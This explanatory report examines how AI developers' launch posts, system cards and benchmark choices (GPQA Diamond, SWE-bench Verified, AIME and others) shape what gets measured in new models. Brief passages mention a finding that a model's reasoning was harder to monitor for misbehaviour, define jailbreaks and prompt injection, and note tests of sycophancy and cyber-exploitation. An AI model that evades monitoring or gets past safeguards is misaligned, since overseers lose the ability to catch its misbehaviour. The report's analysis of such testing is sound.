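# How AI developers' reporting conventions shape which model properties are measured

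## What do developers publish about a new model?

AI developers, the companies and institutes that build and release AI models, publish test results with each major new model. They run most of the tests themselves and largely choose which results to publish. Customers, journalists, governments and researchers rely on those results, often without being able to repeat the tests.

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 is a representative example. The company itself published three documents about the model. One of them, *GPT-6 Astra*, is a launch post, which is the public announcement of a model, usually a blog post with a table of selected scores. It contains prices, product demonstrations, praise from customers such as the trading firm Jane Street, and 40 rows of scores in nine groups, from computer use to abstract reasoning. The columns cover six models, two from OpenAI and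 four from its rivals Anthropic and Google, and many cells are blank.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the same date. A system card is a longer release document that focuses on safety tests and deployment decisions. This one has chapters on harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts that try to get past a model's safeguards), health, hallucination, alignment, and the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for grading dangerous capabilities. OpenAI wrote the card, but the UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluation group Apollo Research ran some of the tests. The card gives much more room to bad news than the launch post does. For example, OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor for misbehaviour than its predecessor's. The launch post has one paragraph on this, while the system card has a chapter of nearly 30 pages on monitoring.

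OpenAI published a shorter web page, *Safety overview* (2026), the same day. It mainly reports that Astra is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, meaning that with the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

The fourth document, *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), also appeared on launch day but came from an independent testing company, Artificial Analysis. Astra scored 61 on the company's Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks, level with the older GPT-5.6 Sol and 5 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI had introduced Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", but it included these index figures in its own table.

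These documents can change after release. On September 22, within three weeks of launch, OpenAI corrected the scores in Astra's card for HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because the earlier run was misconfigured. It also added a note that it had updated some of the alignment tests.

The big November releases came with much the same set of documents. Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and a system card on November 9. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed that card section by section and found no meaningful change in its summary of the model's training. Eight days later, OpenAI published *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), and an outside organization, Artificial Analysis, published *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

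### Where the formats came from

The model card, which predates the system card, describes a model's intended uses, test results and limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) as a short sheet of standard facts, under nine headings, that should accompany every trained model. Above all, they wanted developers to break down results by group, such as age, sex or skin type, and by combinations of these. A model can have high overall accuracy while failing badly for a small group, because a small group hardly affects the average. Their worked examples were a classifier that detects smiles in photographs and another that rates comments for toxicity, both single-task models whose errors were easy to count.

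The system card was a response to criticism of the model card. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, credit Meta with formalising it on the argument that risk arises in the whole product, including its data and interface, and not just in the model. Meta's 22 cards mostly explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank the content they see. OpenAI used the name for generative models, publishing a system card for its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022 and one for GPT-4 in March 2023, which was among the first for a large language model.

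OpenAI attached the GPT-4 card to a technical report, a developer's paper on how it built a model and how the model scored. But OpenAI declined to disclose the model's size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. The chapter on data and training in OpenAI's card for Astra is about a page long. Developers that let anyone download their models' weights, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, have written much fuller technical reports.

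The names of these documents are a poor guide to their contents. Anthropic published a "model card" for Claude 3 in 2024 and a "system card" for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later. Sidhpurwala and colleagues note that Google mostly uses "model card". Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes", which serve roughly the same purpose.

Developers still publish model cards in their original, short form on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on all 1.86 million models there and found that 67% had a card. That share overstates how well the models are documented, because any text counts as a card. The shortest card had 11 characters, and the median was about 238 words. They also found that cards tend to get shorter, and to rely more on templates and automatic text, as people adapt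 one model into another.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1, is at the other extreme, with more than 200 pages. Most of the 2019 headings have some equivalent in it, usually under a different name.

| Heading in the 2019 template | Counterpart in the 2026 card |
|---|---|
| Model details | An introduction: one model in two configurations, text output only, knowledge up to June 2026 |
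| Intended use | A pointer to Anthropic's separate Usage Policy, which sets out prohibited uses |
| Factors (groups and conditions across which results may vary) | No section of its own |
| Metrics | No section of its own; they come with each test |
| Evaluation data | No section of its own; they come with each test |
| Training data | One paragraph: a "proprietary mix" of public web material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data |
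| Quantitative analyses, by group | About three pages on a bias benchmark and a short section on languages |
| Ethical considerations | Chapters on misuse, harmful requests and alignment; a paragraph on crowd workers |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remarks on particular tests, such as a section on blind spots in an automated audit of behaviour |

The breakdown by group has shrunk the most. The card instead has nearly 50 pages on alignment, 40 on capabilities and 27 on model welfare (whether things go well or badly for the model itself), none of which were in the template. Neglect partly explains the change, but a chatbot also lacks the single task and definable population of faces that a smile detector has. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) point out that the 2019 guidance predates general-purpose models. It has no rule for linking each claimed capability to a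 benchmark, a prompt and a metric, and no dedicated place for safety tests.

### How a model gets its score

Most of the numbers in these documents come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. Between the tasks and the published number lie several decisions:

1. The benchmark's authors write the tasks and settle what counts as success, for example a matching answer or code that passes a set of checks. They also issue new versions and subsets. OpenAI's figure for OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, comes from a subset that works without internet access.
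2. The tester picks a version of the model and decides whether to leave its safeguards on. Anthropic tests Mythos 5.1 to see what the model can do underneath, and Fable 5.1 to see what the public will get.
3. The tester chooses the prompt, the tools and the surrounding software. On FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, OpenAI gave Astra a standing instruction to follow each project's conventions and avoid needless test files.
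4. The tester sets the number of attempts and the reasoning budget, which is how much the model may work through before it answers. OpenAI's table gives the highest score that a model reached at any effort setting.
5. The model does the tasks and a grader marks them. The grader may be a program, a person or another model: OpenAI had GPT-5.4 mark the answers on HealthBench Professional. Refusals need a rule too. When safeguards made Claude Fable 5 decline a prompt, outside evaluators could count a failure or pass the prompt to an older model, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.
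6. The tester turns the marks into one number, sometimes with partial credit or a correction for length. The developer then decides whether to print it.

The evaluation setup is everything besides the model that affects the score, including the prompt and the grader. Dhar and colleagues want reports to link every score to its benchmark, metric and prompting method, because changing the prompt alone can change a score significantly.

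The number of attempts can matter just as much. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are 55.9% and 68.7%. Astra therefore leads by 32.1 points on one attempt and 30.5 on four, but comparing its four-attempt score with Sol's single-attempt score would give a lead of 43.3 points.

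Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on a single attempt and 68.7% within four attempts. If its chance had been 55.9% on every task and each attempt had been independent, it would have solved about 96% within four attempts (1 − 0.441⁴). Retrying helps when a failure was due to chance, but most of Sol's failures were evidently on tasks it could rarely or never do. The single-attempt figure is closer to what a user who asks once sees, and the four-attempt figure is closer to what a patient attacker could get.

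### What can go wrong with a score

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so near the ceiling that it no longer separates them. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, is saturated. The six models in OpenAI's table score between 92.6% and 96.0%, a difference of about seven questions. OpenAI uses the word more loosely when it writes that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar game-like environments, with 99.9%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on that test, so it still clearly separates the two models, but it has no room left to measure an improvement on Astra.

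Contamination occurs when test material gets into a model's training data, so a high score may partly reflect memory. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can produce working attacks on known software flaws. OpenAI acknowledged concerns that exposure to old flaws might have affected such results, and built a second version using flaws from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The drop makes Astra's perfect score look much less informative, but it is not a clean measure of contamination because the newer flaws may be harder to exploit.

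Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. It was in doubt in Anthropic's test of whether Mythos 5.1 could run political influence campaigns. A variant of the model without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and because its targets were simulated people, so success with them might not carry over to real ones.

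Who publishes a result also matters. Results are first-party if the model's own developer publishes them and third-party if anyone else does. A first-party result can still come from an outside tester, as when OpenAI includes findings by the UK's AI Security Institute in its own system card. A third-party publisher may also have an interest in the result, as when OpenAI runs HealthBench Professional on Claude models, which compete with its own, and publishes the scores. Anthropic generally takes its figures for rival models from their developers or from public leaderboards, but sometimes runs the tests itself.

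Third parties also choose what to test. In a November article, Artificial Analysis scored GPT-6.2 Astra on two of its own benchmarks, one for building interactive 3D scenes and one for robotics. The article also included a result on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a test of scientific work by AI agents that had already appeared in Anthropic's system card of September 1 and OpenAI's launch post two days later. Artificial Analysis may have followed the developers, or all three may have used the benchmark because they thought it was a good test or because customers were asking for it. Developers decide what to publish about their own models, but it is unclear whether that decision also determines what everyone else measures.

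## Which benchmarks do developers report, and how do new ones spread?

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) gives the fullest count of the benchmarks in launch posts, though it covers only 2025. It lists 231 different benchmarks across 139 model releases from 11 developers. Most appeared only a few times, but much of the industry reported a small group of them, most often a school mathematics contest and a set of graduate science questions.

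Seven of the developers are Western (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). The researchers chose them for their results in Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, and for their place among the notable models in the Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field. They read the main announcement of each release and recorded its benchmarks by hand. According to the documentation of their dataset, *benchmarking cultures 25*, they counted a benchmark only if the developer named it and showed a score for it in a main table or figure. No benchmark met that rule in 27 of the 139 releases, which left 112.

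The researchers also read the paper behind each benchmark, noted what its authors claimed to measure, and sorted the benchmarks into 22 categories. One researcher sorted them and the other two reviewed the results, so they did not measure how often independent readers would agree.

### The most popular benchmarks

A simple count of releases would favour the benchmarks reported by whichever developer releases the most models. Baack and colleagues therefore ranked benchmarks by a popularity score, the square root of the product of the number of developers and the number of releases. For example, a benchmark that appeared in 18 releases by eight developers would score √(8 × 18) = 12, ranking above one that appeared in 32 releases by two developers, which would score √(2 × 32) = 8.

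The correction is only partial, because the first benchmark's score would still double if the same two developers featured it in four times as many releases. The sample also has 94 open-weight models, which anyone can download, compared with 35 closed models and 10 fully open-source ones. The overall ranking therefore gives more weight to the habits of open-weight developers.

| Benchmark | Content | Overall rank | Western developers | Chinese developers | Closed models | Open-weight models |
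|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | US school mathematics contest | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 2 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 3 | 6 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 4 | 7 | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| AIME 2024 | The previous year's contest | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| MMMU | College-level questions with images | 6 | 2 | 30 | 2 | 11 |
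| SWE-bench Verified | Real software faults to fix | 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 9 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 10 | 14 | 8 | 35 | 6 |

AIME 2025 ranks first overall because it does well in all of these groups, though it leads none of them. In their discussion, the researchers call GPQA Diamond the most frequently highlighted benchmark, which contradicts both this ranking and their own frequency figures. GPQA Diamond does lead among Western developers and among closed models, which may explain the error.

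AIME 2025 appeared in 46.8% of the releases they analysed. The share falls to 24.5% for the tenth most frequent benchmark and 16.0% for the fifteenth. The researchers do not state the total behind these percentages. A total of 94 releases fits all three, and neither 139 nor 112 does. They probably reached 94 by merging different sizes of the same model, which they say they did for the analysis. With that total, AIME 2025 appeared in 44 releases.

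Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's releases, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. By subtraction, about 17 were reported by six or more developers. Baack and colleagues conclude that launch posts offer very little basis for comparing models. That seems right for most of the 231, but the percentages somewhat overstate the problem because the sample includes models for images, audio and video, and the dataset lists benchmarks for music, speech translation and image editing. If few developers build speech translation models, few will report speech translation scores. The number of benchmarks shared by two competing models of the same kind would be more informative, but the study does not give it.

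The researchers classify 10 of the 15 most popular benchmarks as testing mathematics at least in part. They report this share as 41.7% because they divide by 24 category labels rather than 15 benchmarks. The count of 10 is slightly too high because it includes GPQA Diamond, whose questions are all in chemistry, physics or biology according to the same paper's breakdown of subjects.

Of the benchmarks in the launch posts, 71.9% dated from 2023 or later. OpenAI published *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) on August 13, 2024, but Baack and colleagues date the benchmark to 2025 and name it as by far the most widely adopted from that year, probably because the page also says that OpenAI updated it on February 24, 2025. With SWE-bench Verified excluded, the most widely adopted 2025 benchmark is Humanity's Last Exam, published that January. AIME 2025 spread further, but it is a contest with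 no academic paper, and the dataset gives it no publication date.

According to the study, none of the 231 benchmarks addresses bias, potential harms or safety. The researchers excluded model cards because they wanted to know how developers advertise to the general public, and they acknowledge that developers usually put such results in model cards. By contrast, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) includes such tests in its table of benchmark use in commercial releases up to March 2026. The table lists BBQ, a test of social bias, for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For xAI's Grok 4.1, it lists a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons.

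Even for launch posts, the claim depends on a narrow meaning of safety. The dataset contains several tests of factual accuracy and HealthBench, and the researchers' definition of HealthBench's category mentions the safety of answers to health questions. The study supports a narrower claim, that launch posts in 2025 included no benchmark for bias, misuse or prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads.

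### One benchmark, several labels

Developers also choose how to categorize a benchmark. LiveCodeBench presents its programming problems as a test of coding ability, but only 53.7% of launch posts presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have listed it under reasoning, and DeepSeek and Z.ai have also connected it with agents. xAI listed it under "Coding" in one release and "Cost-efficient Intelligence" in another. Alibaba has put it under instructions, "post-training" and "text". Baack and colleagues found similar inconsistencies for every benchmark they examined.

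Some of these labels are more misleading than others. "Cost-efficient Intelligence" turns a score on programming problems into a statement about general ability and price. But programming does take reasoning, and "text" and "post-training" look like headings that sort a table by type of model or stage of development, so readers probably wouldn't take them as claims about what the test measures. The remaining 46.3% is therefore an upper bound on how often developers mislabelled the test, and the true figure is probably much lower.

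Some of the broad labels developers use come from the papers that introduced the benchmarks. Baack and colleagues examined the five most popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning: GPQA Diamond, MMMU, MMLU-Pro, MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam. At least one of the five appeared in 74.5% of releases. Science makes up 30.4% of their questions, and about a third of the science is mathematics. Law makes up 7.3%, and art and design 3.1%. The papers behind these tests distinguish knowledge from reasoning without defining either, so a developer who reports an MMLU-Pro score under "reasoning" is using a label that the MMLU-Pro paper left vague. The MMLU-Pro and MMMU papers also present their tests as ways to track progress towards "Expert AGI", a level at which an AI system would match the top tenth of skilled adults on a wide range of tasks. Neither paper specifies which tasks a test of Expert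 AGI would have to include.

### Who writes the benchmarks

Of the people who wrote the 231 benchmarks, 43.9% worked in industry and 39.0% in universities. Most of the rest worked for non-profits, and 0.4% for governments. For benchmarks published in 2025, industry's share rises to 49.3% and that of universities falls to 33.0%. Among Western authors, industry's share was 52.3% overall and 64.5% for 2025. (The paper attributes this second pair of figures to Western developers, but the dataset's documentation shows that it describes authors.)

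Baack and colleagues infer a decline in independent benchmarks from these figures. The evidence is thin, because they collected launch posts from only one year. The older benchmarks in their sample are the ones developers still used in 2025, which may not resemble those used in 2022. The percentages are also shares of authors, so a benchmark with 50 authors counts ten times as much as one with five.

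A more direct sign of developers' influence is that they create benchmarks for their own models. The researchers found 36 benchmarks, about one in six of the total, that a developer had wholly or partly created and then reported for at least one of its own models. OpenAI had created 10 of the benchmarks it highlighted. Nineteen of the 36 (52.8%) date from 2025, compared with 28.1% of all benchmarks in the dataset. Some first appeared as part of a launch. *benchmarking cultures 25* lists OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4.1 as the original source for GraphWalks, for example.

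Developers can have legitimate reasons to release a benchmark alongside a new model. *VERA-MH* (2026), a paper about an evaluation of AI in mental health, accepts that a developer may need a new test when its model has saturated the old ones or can do something that nobody has tested before. It also warns that releasing the two together can advertise the model as better than its competitors, especially if the model scores highest because its developer had access to the test during training. This warning is an argument about incentives rather than a measured result, and Baack and colleagues did not check whether developers do better on their own benchmarks than their rivals do.

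OpenAI's SWE-bench Verified is the best example of a developer's benchmark that the rest of the industry adopted. University researchers built the original SWE-bench from bugs reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a project's code and a bug report and has to change the code to fix the bug. Two sets of hidden tests show whether the change fixes the bug and whether it breaks anything else. OpenAI found that many of the tasks were unfair because the bug report was too vague or the tests rejected correct solutions. One test required a warning with exact wording that did not appear in the report.

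OpenAI hired 93 experienced Python programmers to examine 1,699 of the tasks. Three of them judged each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of the three found a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI built the new 500-task version from the rest with the original authors' help. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original version to 33.2% on the new one. Part of the increase may have come from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening removed impossible tasks as well as hard ones.

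OpenAI developed SWE-bench Verified for its Preparedness Framework, to measure how close its models were to acting autonomously. A test that underestimated the models would have hidden a risk. A year later, SWE-bench Verified was the fourth most popular benchmark in announcements of closed models, where a high score counts in a model's favor.

### How GPQA Diamond became a science score

GPQA Diamond had a similar start. David Rein and colleagues published GPQA in November 2023 for research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Researchers can imitate that situation by giving a non-expert a hard question and help from a model, then checking whether the non-expert reaches the right answer. For this to work, experts must agree on the answers so that researchers can mark the results, and non-experts must be unable to look the answers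 up so that they have to rely on the model. *Safetywashing* (2024), a critical study of safety benchmarks, quotes Rein and colleagues' hope that such experiments would help people get "truthful information" from systems with superhuman abilities.

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a set of 448 four-option multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. Other experts in the same field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting questions where they later recognised a mistake. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, although they spent more than half an hour on average and had full access to the web. The Diamond set is the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong.

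GPQA is also convenient for testing models because its answers are objective, its questions are hard, and a search engine does not help much. Anthropic used it for this within four months of its release. *The Claude 3 Model Family*, Anthropic's model card of March 2024, describes GPQA as a new evaluation "of particular interest" because of its difficulty and reports a score of 50.4% on the Diamond set for Claude 3 Opus, the company's best model. Scores varied so much from run to run that Anthropic averaged ten runs and shuffled the answer options each time. The results table includes a GPT-4 score of 35.7%, copied from the GPQA paper, but no scores for Google's Gemini models.

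In the launch post, which AIwire (2024) reprinted, Anthropic listed GPQA among the "common evaluation benchmarks", although it was not yet common, and described it as "graduate level expert reasoning" without mentioning oversight. The model card also used QuALITY, the other dataset that *Safetywashing* lists as a standard tool of oversight research, as an ordinary test of reading comprehension. Anthropic probably noticed GPQA early because, as *Safetywashing* points out, scalable oversight was already popular among researchers there and at Google DeepMind.

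The label for the same questions soon changed. Anthropic's June 2024 *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum*, which covers Claude 3.5 Sonnet, describes GPQA as a measure of graduate-level science "knowledge" and uses the label "general reasoning" for MMLU.

OpenAI's September launch post for the o1 model, *Learning to reason with LLMs*, called GPQA Diamond "a difficult intelligence benchmark" that tests expertise in chemistry, physics and biology. OpenAI recruited people with PhDs to take the test. A fair comparison required new experts because the Diamond set consists of questions that the original experts got right, which would inflate their scores. The new experts averaged just under 70% and o1 scored 78%, but OpenAI warned that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in general. A press account that appears in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1* described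 o1 as the first large language model to "beat PhD-level scholars" on the hardest GPQA questions.

By 2025, GPQA Diamond was the benchmark Western developers favoured most. Its scores are now usually taken as a measure of general scientific ability, which is more than its content supports. According to Baack and colleagues, its questions are 47% chemistry, 43% physics and 10% biology, which means about 20 biology questions. All the questions are multiple choice, so the benchmark does not test whether a model can design an experiment or notice a flawed one.

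Baack and colleagues also argue that a high score suggests the model has outpaced human oversight and may be dangerous, because the test was written for situations in which people struggle to check a model's answers. This goes too far. A high score shows that a model can answer questions that most non-experts cannot, but it does not show how well people can supervise the model with good methods, which is what the experiments were supposed to find out. The developers' labels refer to science and intelligence, but not to supervision.

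### What makes a benchmark spread

In this work, no one asked developers why they chose one benchmark over another. Baack and colleagues counted only benchmarks that appeared in at least one launch post, so they could not compare these with benchmarks that appeared in none. Still, the history of GPQA Diamond and the 2025 data give some support to five explanations, though much more to some than to others.

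The best-supported explanation for why developers adopt a new benchmark is that it leaves room for scores to rise. Anthropic said it was interested in GPQA partly because the test is difficult. In its table, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 were 0.4 points apart on MMLU and 0.1 points apart on two older tests of common sense, where both scored above 95%, but they were 14.7 points apart on GPQA Diamond. A gap that large is equally useful for measuring a difference and for advertising one, so we can't tell from the table which motive came first.

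The 2025 rankings show the same pattern. MMLU, which dates from 2020, ranks first for fully open-source models but 35th for closed ones, which were generally stronger. Scores on GPQA Diamond itself now have little room to rise, since the best one listed by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, is 97%.

Published scores for rival models may also help a benchmark spread, though the evidence for this is weaker. They let a developer fill in a comparison table without testing anyone else's model. The paper that introduced GPQA included a score for GPT-4, which Anthropic copied to compare with Opus's. The size of Opus's lead depended on which GPT-4 score was used. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* gives GPT-4's score at the time as 39%, which would have cut the lead from 14.7 points to 11.4.

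If each developer adopts what others already report, popularity should feed on itself. Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of MMLU, makes exactly this claim in the Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*: the most used benchmarks are the likeliest to gain further use. That is an experienced designer's opinion. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, offer some data. They gave each benchmark in a public registry an influence score:

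influence = log(1 + citations) + 0.25 × log(1 + GitHub stars)

GitHub stars are bookmarks that programmers give to software projects. The researchers then divided each benchmark's score among its authors' institutions. The shares were extremely unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.89, where 0 means equal shares and 1 means one institution has everything. In their simulation, influence became less concentrated when new benchmarks arrived faster, while stronger penalties for overfitting (tuning models to a particular test) had little effect.

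This fits the idea that success breeds success, but it does not establish it for launch posts, because citations and stars measure the attention of researchers and programmers, not the choices of the 11 developers. A few benchmarks could also be popular simply because they are better. MMMU ranks second among Western developers and 30th among Chinese ones, which could be because developers mostly copy their nearest competitors, but the two groups may also have released different kinds of models. A proper test would measure whether a developer becomes more likely to report a benchmark after a rival does, controlling for the benchmark's age and subject. The 2025 dataset has the dates needed for this, though Baack and colleagues did not attempt it. Shared use is clearly not a condition for appearing in a launch post, since 146 benchmarks were each reported by only one developer.

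Being easy to run also helps a benchmark spread, at least for GPQA. A program can mark its multiple-choice answers, and free code for running it is easy to find. OpenAI includes GPQA in *simple evals*, a public collection of the code behind its published scores. Epoch AI runs GPQA Diamond with open-source software and publishes its version of the task. Hendrycks advises designers to keep a test cheap, avoid human graders and report a single number, because busy researchers will otherwise ignore the test.

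The two most popular benchmarks of 2025 follow that advice but have far fewer questions than Hendrycks recommends. GPQA Diamond has 198 and AIME 2025 has 30, while Hendrycks recommends at least a few thousand so that a difference of one percentage point is meaningful. For a model that gets half the answers right, the standard error from the choice of questions alone, √(0.5 × 0.5 / n), is about 3.6 points on GPQA Diamond and 9 points on AIME 2025. Averaging ten runs, as Anthropic did, removes much of the randomness in the model's answers but doesn't reduce the error from having so few questions. Developers seem willing to give up a lot of precision for a short, cheap test.

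Ease cannot be the whole explanation, though. SWE-bench Verified ranked seventh overall even though it needs a working copy of each software project and OpenAI had to help build special software to make the test reliable. It ranked higher among closed models than among open-weight ones. One guess is that the developers of closed models have more money and engineers to spare.

The idea that developers choose benchmarks to suit the products they sell is mostly conjecture. Baack and colleagues found that tests of agents, meaning models that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps, became more common in launch posts during 2025, while tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge became less common. All 12 benchmarks that they class as strategic planning date from that year. Developers were selling agents by then, which fits the commercial explanation. But progress in the models would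 have produced the same pattern without any marketing motive, because a test of agents is not much use until models can do some of the tasks. OpenAI gives a different reason for SWE-bench Verified, which it describes as a way to measure risk.

The o1 launch suggests that benchmarks also appeal to developers when they allow an easily understood comparison with people. Few customers know whether 78% is a good score, but they understand a comparison with PhDs. Hendrycks recommends human baselines for this reason, and prefers tests on which a model can do better than an expert. GPQA was published with scores for experts and non-experts. One case is too little to show that these scores led to its adoption, particularly since OpenAI collected its own human scores.

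Inclusion in public indices is the weakest of the five explanations. Epoch AI shows GPQA Diamond scores on the same pages as its overall ranking of models. A developer that expects outsiders to run a test anyway has a reason to run it first and publish the result. But there is no evidence that a developer has adopted a benchmark for this reason, and developers' choices can easily influence which benchmarks outsiders use instead. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) selected important benchmarks to check for errors by combining the tables from five release reports, including those for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and keeping every benchmark that at least two of the reports cited. It assumed that developers had chosen their benchmarks independently, which would make agreement between two of them a sign of importance. Agreement is much weaker evidence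 of importance if developers copy their comparison tables from one another.

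## Why do some benchmarks stay in reports and others disappear?

Developers often keep reporting a benchmark long after it has stopped distinguishing the best models from one another. In a sample of 117 models, 61 had reported scores on AIME 2025, a school mathematics contest, although the average score was about 89%. Only 10 had reported scores on GSM8K, an older set of school math word problems with slightly less room for improvement.

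Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, took benchmark scores from the technical reports of models released between 2025 and April 2026. They found 416 candidate benchmarks, kept 158, and rated the "health" of each, meaning how useful it still is for comparing models.

### How the Benchmark Health Index works

The index has three parts with nearly equal weights. Discrimination (32.6%) measures how far apart the models' scores are. It combines the share of model pairs that differ by more than 2% of the benchmark's observed range with the distance between the 10th and 90th percentile scores. Anti-saturation (35.7%) measures how much room is left for scores to rise. Impact (31.6%) measures adoption and gives more weight to reports on stronger models.

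Headroom and adoption both require an estimate of each model's capability, θ. Zhu and colleagues calculate it from how often the model beats others on all the other benchmarks, and reduce it somewhat for models with few scores. They leave out the benchmark they are rating so that it can't influence its own result. The formulas are:

static headroom = 1 − Σ(θ × score) / Σθ

projected headroom = 1 − (average score + 30 × average daily gain)

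headroom = 0.8 × static headroom + 0.2 × projected headroom

adoption = √(Σθ of models with a reported score / Σθ of all 117 models)

Scores run from 0 to 1. Static headroom covers only models with a reported score, while projected headroom is a 30-day projection that can't go below zero. For AIME 2025, static headroom is 0.1122 and projected headroom is 0.1284, so combined headroom is 0.8 × 0.1122 + 0.2 × 0.1284 = 0.115. For Humanity's Last Exam, combined headroom is 0.630.

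The square of the adoption figure is the share of the sample's total capability that comes from models with a reported score. If that share is larger than the proportion of models with a reported score, the benchmark is used mainly for stronger models.

| Benchmark | Models with a score | Share of the 117 models | Share of total capability | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 74 | 63% | 67% | 0.164 |
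| AIME 2025 | 61 | 52% | 52% | 0.115 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 56 | 48% | 59% | 0.630 |
| MMLU | 21 | 18% | 11% | 0.119 |
| MMMLU (MMLU in translation) | 17 | 15% | 20% | 0.114 |
| GSM8K | 10 | 9% | 4% | 0.087 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 9 | 8% | 11% | 0.610 |

GSM8K and MMLU now appear mostly in reports on weaker models. This suggests that the developers of the strongest models drop old benchmarks first, though data from a single point in time can't show who dropped them first.

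The headroom figure depends heavily on which models have scores. Headroom is 0.209 for AIME 2024, 0.115 for AIME 2025 and 0.056 for AIME 2026. The newest contest probably has the lowest figure because developers report it only for recent, strong models, not because it is easier. The best scores can also be far above the average. A headroom of 0.630 on Humanity's Last Exam implies that models averaged a little under 40%, but by August 2026 Claude Opus 5 had scored 64.7% with tools.

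Zhu and colleagues also write, incorrectly, that scores from weak models reduce headroom the most. Their formula gives more weight to strong models, and their own test results are consistent with the formula. Lowering some scores by 30 points changed headroom by a median of 0.091 when they belonged to the strongest tenth of models and 0.033 when they belonged to the weakest tenth.

A benchmark can also rate as healthy mainly because it is popular. AIME 2025 ranks 16th of 158, and 46% of its rating comes from adoption. The researchers checked the index by comparing seven benchmarks widely considered saturated with a group still in active use, and the active group rated much higher. But they chose that group partly because recent reports on leading models still included it, so the check is somewhat circular.

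Three of the five authors work at Alibaba's DAMO Academy, which supported the research, and Alibaba's own models are in the sample. The company therefore has an interest in which benchmarks look healthy. However, the ratings are calculated mechanically from published scores, and the code is public. The choice of the 117 models could more easily introduce bias, since a sample with more Chinese models would favour the benchmarks that Chinese developers report.

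The index also excludes any benchmark with scores from fewer than three models. This is statistically sound, because two models form only one pair to compare, but the rule, along with some merging of versions, removed 258 candidates, or 62%. The removed benchmarks probably include new ones, specialised ones, and ones that a developer wrote for its own models. They also include any that developers had almost abandoned by 2025, so the index mostly covers benchmarks that stayed in use and is a poor guide to why others disappear.

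### Does saturation end a benchmark's use?

Across the 158 benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.03 between headroom and the number of models with a score. The most widely reported benchmarks therefore don't tend to have more headroom, as they would if developers dropped benchmarks once scores neared the maximum.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, reached a similar result by another method. They studied 60 text benchmarks, which they drew from 61 developer documents and from the research literature. The correlation between a benchmark's saturation and how often it appeared in technical reports was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Their measure of saturation is:

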